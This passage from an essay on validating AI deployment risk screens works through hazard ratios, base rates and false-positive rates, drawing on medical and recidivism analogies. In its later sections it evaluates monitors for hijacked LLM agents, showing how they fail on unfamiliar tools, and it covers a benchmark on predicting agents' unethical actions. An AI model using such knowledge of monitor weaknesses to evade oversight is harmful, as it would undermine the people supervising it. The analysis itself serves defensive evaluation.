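Krstajic warned that hazard ratios, like the curves, may be wrong when a validation sample's survival rate doesn't match the population's. In the simulated test, the hazard ratio does depend heavily on the survival rate when events are common. The implied ratio is about 1.35 if 10% of the population survives five years, 1.54 at the simulated rate of 28%, and 2.07 at 90%. But its limit for very rare events is 2.16, so it changes little as survival rises from 90% towards 100%. Over that same range, the gap between the curves falls from 7.2 points to zero.

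### If the hazard ratio stays fixed

The base rate can change because the population changes or because researchers follow the same deployments for longer. In the second case, there is no good reason to expect sensitivity and specificity to stay the same.

In Krstajic's simulation, for example, the survival times came from exponential distributions, in which the hazard never changes, so the true hazard ratio is the same at every horizon. The five-year curves imply a hazard ratio of 1.54. With constant hazards that match those curves, the test would have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 51% at six months, compared with 55% and 64% at five years. Its odds ratio would be 1.59 at six months and 2.16 at five years.

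Here the hazard ratio stays constant while the odds ratio changes, the reverse of what happens with fixed error rates. The risk ratio changes under either assumption. Stare and Maucort-Boulch simulated two groups of 500 with a constant hazard ratio of 3 and found risk ratios of 3.15, 2.12 and 1.51 at successively later times. They point out that the risk ratio must end up at 1 because everybody eventually dies.

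To see what happens to a screen's accuracy, fix the flagged share f and the hazard ratio H, and write S for the height of the unflagged curve. Then

sensitivity = f(1 − S^H) / [f(1 − S^H) + (1 − f)(1 − S)]

specificity = (1 − f)S / [(1 − f)S + f × S^H]

With 5% of deployments flagged and a hazard ratio of 3, these give:

| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
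| 0.1% | 13.6% | 95.0% | 0.27% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 13.5% | 95.1% | 2.7% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 12.6% | 95.8% | 25.1% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 8.6% | 98.6% | 86.0% | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 5.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.1 | 101 |

As incidents become nearly universal, sensitivity falls towards 5%, the share that a random screen would catch. Specificity rises towards 100%, because almost every flagged deployment has an incident. The odds ratio grows without limit, even though a flag raises the hazard by the same factor throughout. A rather weak screen could therefore have an odds ratio of 101 in a study where 90% of deployments had incidents.

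In the rows for 0.1% and 1%, only the PPV changes much. For rare incidents, 1 − S^H is close to H(1 − S), and the formulas simplify to

sensitivity ≈ fH / (fH + 1 − f)

specificity ≈ 1 − f

The formula gives sensitivity as the flagged group's share of all the risk. If each unflagged deployment contributes one unit of risk, the flagged group contributes fH and the unflagged group contributes 1 − f. The formula is exact at any base rate if the risk ratio is used in place of H. For the more accurate screen at a base rate of 0.1%, f is 5.075% and H is 75.4, which gives a sensitivity of 80.1%, compared with a true value of 80%.

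This is why the choice of assumption makes little difference when incidents are rare. A fixed sensitivity and specificity imply a nearly fixed flagged share and hazard ratio, and vice versa. When incidents are common, the two assumptions lead to quite different predictions, so we have to state which quantities we expect to carry over.

A hazard ratio alone doesn't determine the gap between the curves under either assumption. Dumas and Stensrud describe a treatment that halves the hazard whether or not patients have other illnesses. Without treatment, the yearly hazard is 7.5% for patients with other illnesses and 2.5% for those without. After five years, the treatment has raised survival by 14.9 points in the first group and 5.8 points in the second. If hazards are proportional and the unflagged group's survival is known, the risk ratio is exactly (1 − S^H)/(1 − S), where S is that survival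 and H is the hazard ratio. VanderWeele (2020), in *Optimal approximate conversions of odds ratios and hazard ratios to risk ratios*, derived approximate conversions that minimize the worst-case error when only the range of the risks is known.

A constant hazard ratio is also a strong assumption when groups mix different kinds of members, as flagged and unflagged deployments surely do. In another of Dumas and Stensrud's examples, a treatment halves the hazard for half the patients and does nothing for the others, whose baseline hazard is higher. The ratio is constant within each half, but across the whole trial it starts at 0.83 and then falls, because the patients who don't respond have events sooner and leave the comparison, and the mix of remaining patients changes faster in the treated group.

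This problem is usually much smaller when incidents are rare, because few deployments have an incident and drop out of the comparison. The exception is when a small subgroup has a very high risk. For example, one deployment in a thousand might belong to a criminal group, and all of these might have an incident in January. The base rate is only 0.1%, but none of the group's deployments remain from February on, so the hazard ratio could look very different.

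### Why a large ratio can miss most incidents

If incidents are rare and the 5% of deployments that a screen flags have three times the hazard of the rest, the screen's sensitivity is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.95), or 13.6%, so it misses about 86% of incidents. Unflagged deployments are individually safer, but there are 19 times as many of them.

The share of rare incidents that a screen catches depends on both the hazard ratio and the flagged share:

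| Flagged share | Hazard ratio 3 | Hazard ratio 10 | Hazard ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 33.6% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 34.5% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 90.9% | 98.0% |

To catch 80% of incidents while flagging 5% of deployments, a screen needs a hazard ratio of 76. If it can flag only 1%, it needs a ratio of 396.

Polygenic risk scores are a close real-world match for the 5% example. Each score adds up many small DNA differences that are associated with a disease. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) examines a score for coronary artery disease published in 2023. People in the top 5% of scores have three times the risk of everyone else, yet a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of unaffected people finds only 14% of those who later develop the disease. That detection rate is fairly typical. *Performance of polygenic risk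 scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 926 scores for 310 diseases and found a median detection rate of 11% at the same false-positive rate, with the middle half of the estimates between 8% and 18%.

Two screens can have identical survival curves and still catch very different shares of incidents. *Limitations of Only Reporting the Odds Ratio* (Chatterjee, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two cohorts of patients, whom we can treat as deployments. In the first cohort, 140 of 200 flagged deployments and 60 of 200 unflagged ones have an incident. In the second, the figures are 7 of 10 and 60 of 200. In both cohorts, the flagged curve ends at 30% and the unflagged curve at 70%, the odds ratio is 5.44, and the implied hazard ratio is about 3.4. But the screen catches 70% of incidents in the first cohort,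 where it flags half the deployments, and 10% in the second, where it flags about one in twenty.

Some plots leave out part of the population as well as the group sizes. Hingorani criticises a company's chart of breast cancer incidence by age, which compares only women with the highest 3% of scores, the middle 20% and the lowest 3%. The chart omits 74% of women and, by Hingorani's calculation, 72% of the cancers. An AI provider could produce an equally striking plot by comparing its riskiest tier of accounts with its safest and leaving out the many accounts in between.

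*Limitations of the Odds Ratio* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2005) argues that a medical marker can be strongly associated with a disease and still be poor at identifying who has it. Epidemiologists looking for causes of disease consider an odds ratio of 3 strong. Oestrogen therapy without a second hormone, for instance, roughly triples the risk of endometrial cancer. But a marker with an odds ratio of 3 finds only about 25% of cases if it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. To find 80% of cases, it must wrongly flag almost 60% of healthy people.

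Many screens with different error rates can also have the same odds ratio. In an invented example from Pepe and colleagues, a marker has an odds ratio of about 507 in both men and women. It finds 97% of cases in men with a false-positive rate of 6%, and 94% of cases in women with a false-positive rate of 3%. Pepe and colleagues think the marker works better in women, because screening large numbers of healthy people requires a very low false-positive rate. A developer with few incidents and many customers might well agree, but one trying to prevent a catastrophe might prefer to find the extra 3% of cases.

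Even an odds ratio of 50 is compatible with very different error rates. Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues (2009) note in *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* that it could go with a sensitivity of 55% and a false-positive rate of 2.4%, or with a sensitivity of 97.6% and a false-positive rate of 45%. They suggest that the low sensitivity or the high false-positive rate may be unacceptable. For AI deployments, I think that depends on what a provider does with the flagged deployments. Suppose 100 of 100,000 deployments have an incident. The first screen would flag about 2,450 deployments and catch 55 of the incidents, which could be well worth doing if a person reviews each flag. The second would flag about 45,000 and catch nearly all the incidents. That is far too many for human review, but possibly fine for a response that takes little effort, such as keeping logs for longer.

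Jakobsdottir and colleagues also tried this on their own data on age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Two of the gene variants had odds ratios of about 3, with p-values near 10⁻¹³. A model with three variants could find 74% of cases while wrongly flagging 31% of controls, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 6.3. When they held those error rates fixed, the PPV was 30% at a prevalence of 15%, 12% at 5.5% and 3% at 1.5%. The case-control data couldn't show whether the error rates are the same at every age, and the controls included people who would develop the disease later.

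A modest hazard ratio can still be useful. Pepe and colleagues accept that a marker with a relative risk of 3 can help target prevention or recruit people for trials. Suppose a provider has enough staff to investigate 5,000 of its 100,000 accounts, and 100 accounts will have an incident. It can expect to find 5 of the 100 by picking accounts at random, and about 14 by using a screen that flags 5% of accounts and has a hazard ratio of 3. The screen makes better use of its staff, but it would be a mistake to treat the other 95,000 accounts as cleared, since about 86 of the incidents will come from them.

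The number of incidents that the provider can prevent may be smaller than the number it catches. Levin's formula, which *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* traces to 1953, estimates the share of cases that would disappear if the exposed group had the same risk as everyone else. With flags in place of exposure, it is

f(H − 1) / [1 + f(H − 1)]

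for rare incidents. The denominator is the same as in the sensitivity formula, since fH + 1 − f equals 1 + f(H − 1). For f = 5% and H = 3 the result is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%. So if the provider's investigations made flagged accounts exactly as safe as unflagged ones, about 9 of the 100 incidents would disappear. The screen would have caught about 14, but 4 or 5 of those reflect the risk that any account carries.

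## When most incidents come from deployments that are not dangerous

Most screens are built to detect a hidden property that makes incidents more likely, such as a customer's malicious intent or a model's ability to break into computer networks, rather than the incidents themselves. Deployments without this property can have incidents too. For example, a criminal may steal an honest customer's account, or a harmless model may give somebody bad advice. "Prevalence" can therefore mean either the base rate or the dangerous share, which is the share of deployments that really have the hidden property, whether or not an incident follows.

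If a screen's error rates are fixed for incidents, the hazard ratio hardly changes as incidents become rarer, but if they are fixed for the hidden property of being dangerous, the ratio can fall almost to 1 as dangerous deployments become rarer.

### Two kinds of deployment in each group

Suppose 100 of 100,000 deployments are dangerous, and a screen flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. Each dangerous deployment has a 2% chance of an incident in a year, 20 times the 0.1% chance for an ordinary one.

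| | Dangerous | Ordinary | Expected incidents | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 6.6 | 0.130% |
| Unflagged | 20 | 94,905 | 95.3 | 0.100% |

The flagged group's incident rate is only 1.3 times the other group's, because dangerous deployments account for 2 of the 102 expected incidents. The screen flags 80% of the dangerous deployments, but all the deployments it flags produce only 6.5% of the incidents, compared with 5.1% for a random screen of the same size. A provider would need more than 2,000 incidents, or about twenty years' worth at this rate, to have a good chance of telling a ratio of 1.3 from 1.

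In general, let d be the dangerous share, a the hazard of dangerous deployments and b the hazard of ordinary ones. Measure sensitivity and specificity against the hidden property instead of against incidents. The dangerous shares of the flagged and unflagged groups are then

q₁ = sensitivity × d / [sensitivity × d + (1 − specificity)(1 − d)]

q₀ = (1 − sensitivity) × d / [(1 − sensitivity) × d + specificity × (1 − d)]

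and, at the start of follow-up,

hazard ratio = [q₁a + (1 − q₁)b] / [q₀a + (1 − q₀)b]

For the same screen, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the initial ratios are:

| Dangerous share | a/b = 20 | a/b = 200 | a/b = 2,000 | No background incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 23.1 | 27.4 | 28.0 |
| 1% | 3.5 | 20.2 | 53.2 | 65.6 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 4.0 | 22.9 | 74.8 |

In the last column b is zero, so only dangerous deployments have incidents, and the ratio rises towards the diagnostic odds ratio of 76 as danger becomes rarer. In the first column, where a/b is 20, the ratio falls as danger becomes rarer. When danger is rare, the ratio is roughly 1 + q₁(a/b − 1), where q₁ is the share of flagged deployments that are dangerous. If 0.1% of all deployments are dangerous, q₁ is only 1.6%, and the ratio is about 1 + 0.016 × 19 = 1.3. The ratio can't exceed a/b for any screen,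 so even a perfect screen would have a ratio of only 20 in the first column.

A good detector of a rare danger can thus produce two indistinguishable curves. That is a poor reason to discard the detector if the few incidents it predicts are much worse than the rest.

### How often is a flag right?

A dangerous share near 0.1% is plausible. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. These are signs of distress, and malicious users may be more or less common. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that small measurement differences can considerably change the reported figures for conditions this rare.

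Current detectors can be much less specific than the one in the example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines tools for spotting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scores a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen other run about 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raises about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of runs are attacks. If 0.1% are, only 0.4% of its alerts are correct. These figures are for single runs of an agent, but a screen for deployments with the same error rates and an a/b of 20 would have a hazard ratio of about 2.2 if 2% of deployments were dangerous and 1.07 if 0.1% were.

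The remedy is usually to lower the false-positive rate. In the example with 100 dangerous deployments, cutting that rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the hazard ratio from 1.29 to 9.4, while raising the sensitivity from 80% to 100% would raise it only to 1.37.

Vaccine studies have the same asymmetry. De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, simulated a flu vaccine that prevents 70% of cases and that 10% of children receive. Records that wrongly listed unvaccinated children as vaccinated did the most damage to the estimated effectiveness, while records that missed vaccinated children had a negligible effect. With their figures, wrongly listing half of the unvaccinated children would cut the apparent effectiveness from 70% to about 13%, but missing half of the vaccinated ones would leave it at 69%. (Their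 printed formulas for this kind of error omit a division by the size of each recorded group, so the formulas don't reproduce these numbers as they stand.)

The flagged group's incident rate depends on the share of its members that were flagged correctly. Hempenius, Groenwold and colleagues (2021), in *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology*, give the example of a drug that multiplies a risk by five. If half the people recorded as taking it don't take it, the observed relative risk is 3, whether 1% or 25% of the population uses the drug. Prevalence makes no difference here because the example fixes the share of those records that are correct. A screen normally has a roughly fixed false-positive rate instead, so the share of flags that are correct falls as dangerous deployments become rarer.

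If the records miss half of a drug's users, the relative risk falls to 4.9 when 1% of people take the drug and to 3.2 when 25% do. The drop is larger when more people take the drug because the missed users then make up more of the comparison group.

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses language models to look for faulty answers in its products, and it has sharply reduced their false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags were correct at first. The team then rewrote the instructions, chose a model for each type of fault and, for most types, required several runs to agree before raising a flag. That left 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. If flags on deployments improved by as much, and a/b were 20, the flagged group's initial hazard would be about 10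 times that of an ordinary deployment, instead of 1.1 times.

The stricter system flagged all 570 deliberately bad answers in a separate test set, though those were designed to be unambiguous. It also flagged 43 real faults on the benchmark, compared with 24 for the old system, so the company doesn't seem to have reduced false alarms by missing more faults. Reducing false alarms in a screen for malicious customers might lead to more misses, since those customers are trying to look ordinary.

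### What counts as an incident

A provider can also widen the gap between the curves without changing the screen, by counting fewer kinds of incident. Suppose 0.1% of deployments are dangerous and a/b is 20. If a narrower definition excludes 90% of the incidents at ordinary deployments but none at dangerous ones, a/b rises to 200 and the hazard ratio rises from 1.3 to 4. Excluding 99% would raise the hazard ratio to about 23.

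The same thing happens in the flu example. De Smedt and colleagues assumed that 15% of unvaccinated children would catch flu, and that 30% of all children would get a similar illness from something else. A study that counted every such illness would find cases in 45% of unvaccinated children and 34.5% of vaccinated ones. The vaccine would seem to prevent 23% of cases, even though it prevents 70% of flu. The same formulas show that missing some true flu cases doesn't bias the estimate, provided the study misses them equally often in both groups. A narrow definition of misuse can therefore leave out half of the real misuse without lowering the hazard ratio.

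The background could be large for AI incidents. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, a language model classifies about half of the reports from the public AI Incident Database as intentionally caused. If a study of a screen for malicious customers counted every kind of incident in the database, it would probably include many that the screen was never meant to predict. The mix also changes over time. An earlier version of the repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those reported in 2025. People submit these reports voluntarily, so the shares are only a rough guide to what a provider would see among its own customers.

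Narrowing the definition to the dangerous deployments' incidents would leave only two a year among the 100,000 deployments, 1.6 of them in the flagged group. The true hazard ratio would be about 75, but two incidents are far too few to estimate it. A provider could fix both definitions before anybody looks at the outcomes, then report results for each. If the screen works as intended, the hazard ratio should be clearly higher for the narrow definition.

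### Dangerous deployments leave the comparison first

The share of deployments that are dangerous also falls during a study, because dangerous deployments tend to have their incidents first and leave the comparison. The flagged group's hazard then falls even if no deployment becomes safer.

Suppose 10% of deployments are dangerous, and set the yearly hazards at 1 for those and 0.05 for the rest. With the same screen, and the dangerous share measured among flagged deployments that are still free of incidents:

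| Year | Dangerous share of flagged group | Flagged hazard | Unflagged hazard | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.66 | 0.072 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.44 | 0.059 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.25 | 0.053 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.14 | 0.051 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.064 | 0.050 | 1.3 |

By year five, the flagged curve has fallen to 28% and the unflagged one to 76%, yet the remaining flagged deployments have incidents only slightly more often than the remaining unflagged ones. The log-survival ratio over the five years is 4.6, which doesn't describe the first year or the last. The curves don't have this problem because, as Dumas and Stensrud point out, a group's survival is always the average of its subgroups' survival, weighted by their starting shares.

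The hazard ratio also depends on the age of the deployments. After five years, only about 0.1% of deployments still free of incidents are dangerous. A provider that first ran its screen then would find a hazard ratio of about 1.3 and might conclude that the screen was useless, even though it would have found a ratio of 9.2 if it had screened the same customers when they were new.

Hernán discussed selection of this kind in a 2010 commentary, *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*. His example was a large trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio for the treated women was 1.81 in the first year, about 0.70 after six years, and 1.24 overall. He argued that the treatment could have been harmful throughout, even though the ratio fell below 1, which at face value means the treatment had become protective. If some women were more susceptible than others, the treatment would have brought their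 events forward, leaving fewer susceptible women in the treated group than in the placebo group.

Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, give an example in which half the patients have an unmeasured genetic risk that multiplies their hazard by five. A treatment halves every patient's hazard. The observed hazard ratio starts near 0.5. By time 5 it has risen to about 0.7, because 27% of the surviving treated patients have the genetic risk, compared with 12% of the surviving controls. It returns to 0.5 once almost nobody with the genetic risk is left in either group.

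Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in practice. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 95% interval for the 0.70 ran from 0.42 to 1.14, so the apparent protection could have been chance. In the paper's simulations, hidden susceptibility distorted the results badly only when it was common and had an extremely strong effect. When 2.5% of patients had ten times the normal hazard and about 10% of all patients had an event, the estimated log hazard ratios were at most about 5% too low. The paper also cites a review of 27 large trials that found no systematic weakening of treatment effects.

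That reassurance doesn't apply to risk screens. In these simulations the treatment itself has an effect, and hidden susceptibility only distorts the estimate of it. In the mixture model, a flag doesn't change any deployment's hazard, so the two groups differ only because one contains more dangerous deployments. Once those have had incidents and dropped out, the difference disappears. Suppose 0.1% of deployments are dangerous, with a yearly hazard of 2 against 0.01 for the others. The hazard ratio starts at 4.0 and falls to 1.06 within two years, although only 2% of all deployments have had an incident by then. The drift is negligible only if incidents are rare among the dangerous deployments themselves. With hazards a hundred times smaller than in the table above, the ratio is still 9.2 after five years.

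A falling ratio doesn't prove that selection is the cause, because the members of a flagged group may themselves change. According to *The Sexual Recidivism Rates of Women Are Still Low*, the expected risk that a man who has committed a sexual offence will commit another halves for every five years he goes without one. The riskiest men may have reoffended first, but some of the others may have reformed. *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, however, found a roughly constant hazard for ten years and then a sharp fall, possibly because of supervision in the community, delays in convictions or chance.

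### A cancer trial with an imperfect test

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test a drug that works only in patients with a particular molecular target. They may enrol only patients who test positive for the target and randomise them to the drug or standard treatment. If the test gives false positives, both arms contain patients without the target.

*Addressing Loss of Efficiency Due to Misclassification Error in Enriched Clinical Trials* (Tsai, Lee and Liu, 2016) constructs an example with 480 test-positive patients, 75% of whom had the target. The drug's true hazard ratio was 0.7 in those patients and 1.26 in the rest, so it helped the first group and harmed the second. An ordinary Cox regression gave a hazard ratio of 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.04, so the trial would have failed to show a benefit. The paper's method treats each patient's true status as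 unknown. It estimates the probability that each patient has the target, uses those probabilities to fit a separate hazard ratio for each group, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. It gave a hazard ratio of 0.70 for patients with the target, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.93.

The trial compares two treatments within the test-positive group, and randomisation gives both arms about the same mix of patients at the start. A validation study compares flagged deployments with unflagged ones, and the curves separate because the two groups have different mixes of deployments. The trial therefore shows how false positives dilute an effect, but not how well the test separates patients by prognosis. The trial's test was also right 75% of the time, whereas only 1.6% of the flags were right in the example with 100 dangerous deployments.

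A provider that knew q₁ and q₀ could try a similar correction. The gap between the two groups' hazards is (q₁ − q₀)(a − b), so dividing the observed gap by q₁ − q₀ gives the extra hazard of a dangerous deployment. In that example, q₁ − q₀ is about 0.016, so the division multiplies both the observed gap and its random error by 64. With only 6.6 incidents expected among the flagged deployments, the estimate of a would have a margin of error of more than six percentage points either way, while the true value is 2% a year.

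## Whether a screen's error rates carry over to real use

The calculations so far predicted how a screen would perform where incidents are rarer by assuming that either its error rates or the hazard ratio stayed the same. But populations with different base rates usually differ in other ways too, and some of those differences change the error rates. The base rate itself can't in principle change them, because sensitivity is calculated only from deployments with an incident and specificity only from those without one.

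### Medical tests in different populations

Medicine has the best data on whether a test's error rates carry over, because researchers have tried the same tests in many hospitals and clinics. Across 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies, the share of patients with the disease ranged from 0.1% to 98%. For the same test, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence. The change was statistically significant for 8 of the 23 tests, and in all eight, specificity was lower where the disease was more common.

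CT scans for blood clots in the lungs are an extreme case. In the study with the lowest prevalence (25%), the estimated sensitivity was 69% and the specificity 97%. In the study with the highest prevalence (82%), the estimates were 98% and 58%. The diagnostic odds ratios are nearly the same, about 72 and 68, so the scans distinguished patients with clots from those without about equally well in both studies. Doctors in the high-prevalence study may have been more willing to call a scan positive. The difference still matters to a patient who has a 30% chance of a clot before the scan. A positive result raises that chance to 89% with the error rates estimated for 30% prevalence, but only to 73% with those from a setting where 57% of patients have clots.

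A later analysis of 6,909 studies found the same pattern for specificity and a clearer one for sensitivity. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of correctly flagging a true case were 1.47 times those in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a non-case were 0.47 times as high. If a screen that follows this average pattern has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in a sample with many incidents, it would have about 73% and 97.6% in a sample with few. At a base rate of 0.1%, its PPV would then be 2.9%, compared with 1.6% if the error rates stayed fixed. Assuming fixed rates would thus overestimate false alarms and underestimate missed incidents. AI screens may not follow the medical average, though, so it helps to know what causes the shifts.

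### Why the error rates move

One reason a screen's error rates can change in real use is that the mix of cases differs. Suppose a screen catches 95% of blatant misusers and 50% of careful ones. A researcher who samples misusers from accounts the provider has already closed might get two blatant ones for every careful one, and would measure a sensitivity of 80%. If real use has two careful misusers for every blatant one, the sensitivity there is 65%.

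*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a condition that is a matter of degree, where people count as ill above a cutoff. When the population's average falls, fewer people are ill, and those who are tend to be closer to the cutoff and harder to detect. Healthy people are further below it, so false alarms become rarer. In the model, sensitivity and specificity vary by 30%, and likelihood ratios, the factors by which a test result multiplies the odds, vary tenfold. Many dangerous properties of AI deployments are also matters of degree, such as how much an AI model can help an attacker.

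A screen's specificity also depends on the mix of harmless deployments. A screen for questions about pathogens will rarely flag an accounting firm but may often flag a vaccine laboratory. If a provider signs up more vaccine laboratories, the screen's specificity falls even if the base rate stays the same.

The threshold can also change. Two radiologists may disagree about how suspicious a scan has to look before they call it positive. Software applies the same threshold everywhere, but new kinds of users or tools can shift its scores, which has much the same effect as moving the threshold.

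### What stays stable in predictions of reoffending

Research on people convicted of sexual offences tests the other assumption, that relative risk carries over. Static-99R, a widely used risk scale, adds up points for facts such as a person's criminal history. *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R* (Helmus, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) combined 23 samples totalling 8,106 offenders. Static-99R and Static-2002R ranked offenders about equally well across the samples, but the reoffending rate at any given score varied widely. *Stability and Predictive and Incremental Accuracy of the Individual Items of Static-99R* (Helmus and Thornton, 2015) reports that the rate for a Static-99R score of 2 ranged from 3% to 20% across samples, so a survival curve for people with that score could end at 97% or at 80%.

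A newer study by Lee and Hanson, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?*, had similar results. It covers 7,224 people in 12 samples, each selected relatively randomly from a correctional system. Base rates varied across samples by more than chance would explain, but relative risks didn't.

The stability has limits, because the scale appears to separate people less well when they have already been selected as high-risk. In routine samples, earlier norms gave a five-year reoffending rate of 5.6% for a score of 2 and 20.5% for a score of 6, which is 3.7 times as high. In high-risk samples, the rate for a score of 2 was 11.3%, while selection made relatively little difference to the rates at scores of 6 or higher. If the rate for a score of 6 was about the same in both, the ratio in the high-risk samples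 was only about 1.8. Helmus and Thornton also found that some of the scale's items discriminated less well in such samples.

This is probably because the people making the selection knew things the scale leaves out. A person with a low score who still ends up in a high-risk programme probably has other problems. The same could happen to a provider that validated a screen only on accounts its staff had already picked for review.

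According to *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism* (Helmus, 2021), the best explanation so far for the variation in base rates is that some samples contain more people with risk factors that the scale doesn't measure. Differences in year of release, type of offence and definition of reoffending don't explain much of the variation. Helmus notes that most decisions, such as who should get the closest supervision, need only relative risk. But civil commitment, which detains people after their sentence ends, depends on the absolute probability, which is much less reliable.

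AI providers use risk scores both to rank accounts and to act on those above a set probability of an incident. A provider with the staff to investigate 500 accounts can take the 500 with the highest scores. But a provider that suspends every account with more than a 30% chance of an incident needs to know the incident rate among its own customers.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

Helmus also warns that researchers study high-risk groups more than others, which raises published reoffending rates. The imbalance is far larger in tests of AI detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

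The researchers then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 synthetic records of AI agents using tools for tasks such as email and banking. For each trained detector, they chose a threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. They applied the same threshold to new data and used Bayes' rule to calculate precision, the share of flagged runs that are attacks, at lower attack rates. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 7.6% if 2% of runs were attacks.

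Precision also depends heavily on the mix of harmless runs, so a provider that measures its attack rate correctly can still be wrong about precision by a factor of three. The detector flags 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", meaning harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless runs in the test. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if there were no hard negatives and 3.9% if all harmless runs were hard negatives. With the test's mix of harmless runs, the attack rate would have to rise from about 1% to 3.2% to raise precision from 3.9% to 11.7%.

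The fixed thresholds also failed when the agents used unfamiliar tools. The researchers trained the detectors on four of the five domains and tested them on the fifth, which had its own set of tools. The detector above then flagged 50% to 72% of harmless runs, depending on the domain, compared with 12% to 32% when its training had included that domain. The ranking of detectors also changed. A neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls initially had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for a simple model that ignores tool names. In the unfamiliar domains, the network scored between 0.64 and 0.74, and the simple model between 0.79 and 0.90.

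Results were worse still on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, where none of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. One that reads the full text of each run had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.52 on AgentDojo. When the researchers trained it on AgentDojo, it reached 0.996 there. It had probably learned how each dataset was made. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and in none of its harmless ones, so a detector can do very well by finding those phrases.

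(This detector also raised no false alarms on AgentDrift's 825 harmless test runs, which is less reassuring than it sounds. The true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%, and at an attack rate of 0.1%, precision could then be as low as 15%.)

AlignmentCheck, a monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, didn't need training on either benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, the results were:

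| | AgentDojo | AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 88% | 87% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 3.8% | 31% |
| Precision if 2% of runs are attacks | 32% | 5.4% |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 191 | 15 |

Sensitivity was almost the same on AgentDojo and AgentDrift, but the false-positive rate was eight times as high on AgentDrift. The AgentDojo precision is uncertain because the benchmark has only 392 harmless runs, but even the bottom of its 95% interval (20% to 59%) is well above the 5.4% on AgentDrift. Carrying over a relative measure wouldn't have avoided the problem, because the odds ratio differs by a factor of more than ten. The stability of Static-99R is a finding about that scale, and a provider would have to demonstrate the same stability for a new AI screen.

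### When the ranking of tools survives

A provider that only wants to choose between screens may not need to know the base rate. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for made-up or incorrect citations in scientific papers. Over half of the references in its main test were false. If a more realistic 2% were false, the best independent tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have a precision of about 16%. But the tools' ranking by precision stayed essentially the same at every rate from 1% to 5%. If the error rates stay fixed, the tool with the highest likelihood ratio has the highest precision at any base rate.

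Precision isn't always the right basis for a choice, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a precision of about 10% at a 2% base rate, but it finds 92% of the false citations, compared with 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conference with plenty of reviewers might well prefer Claude.

The ranking of models by a score that combines precision with sensitivity can change with the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps that it will later do something unethical. It has 1,000 action sequences in matched ethical and unethical pairs. On this balanced set, Gemma 3 27B has a higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) than GPT-5.4, at 0.84 against 0.82. If only 8% of sequences were unethical, Gemma's precision would be 35%, while GPT-5.4's would still be 100% because it raised no false alarms. Their F1 scores would then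 be about 0.50 and 0.82. However, GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical sequences, and at the 8% rate no model would have both a miss rate of 25% or less and a precision of at least 70%.

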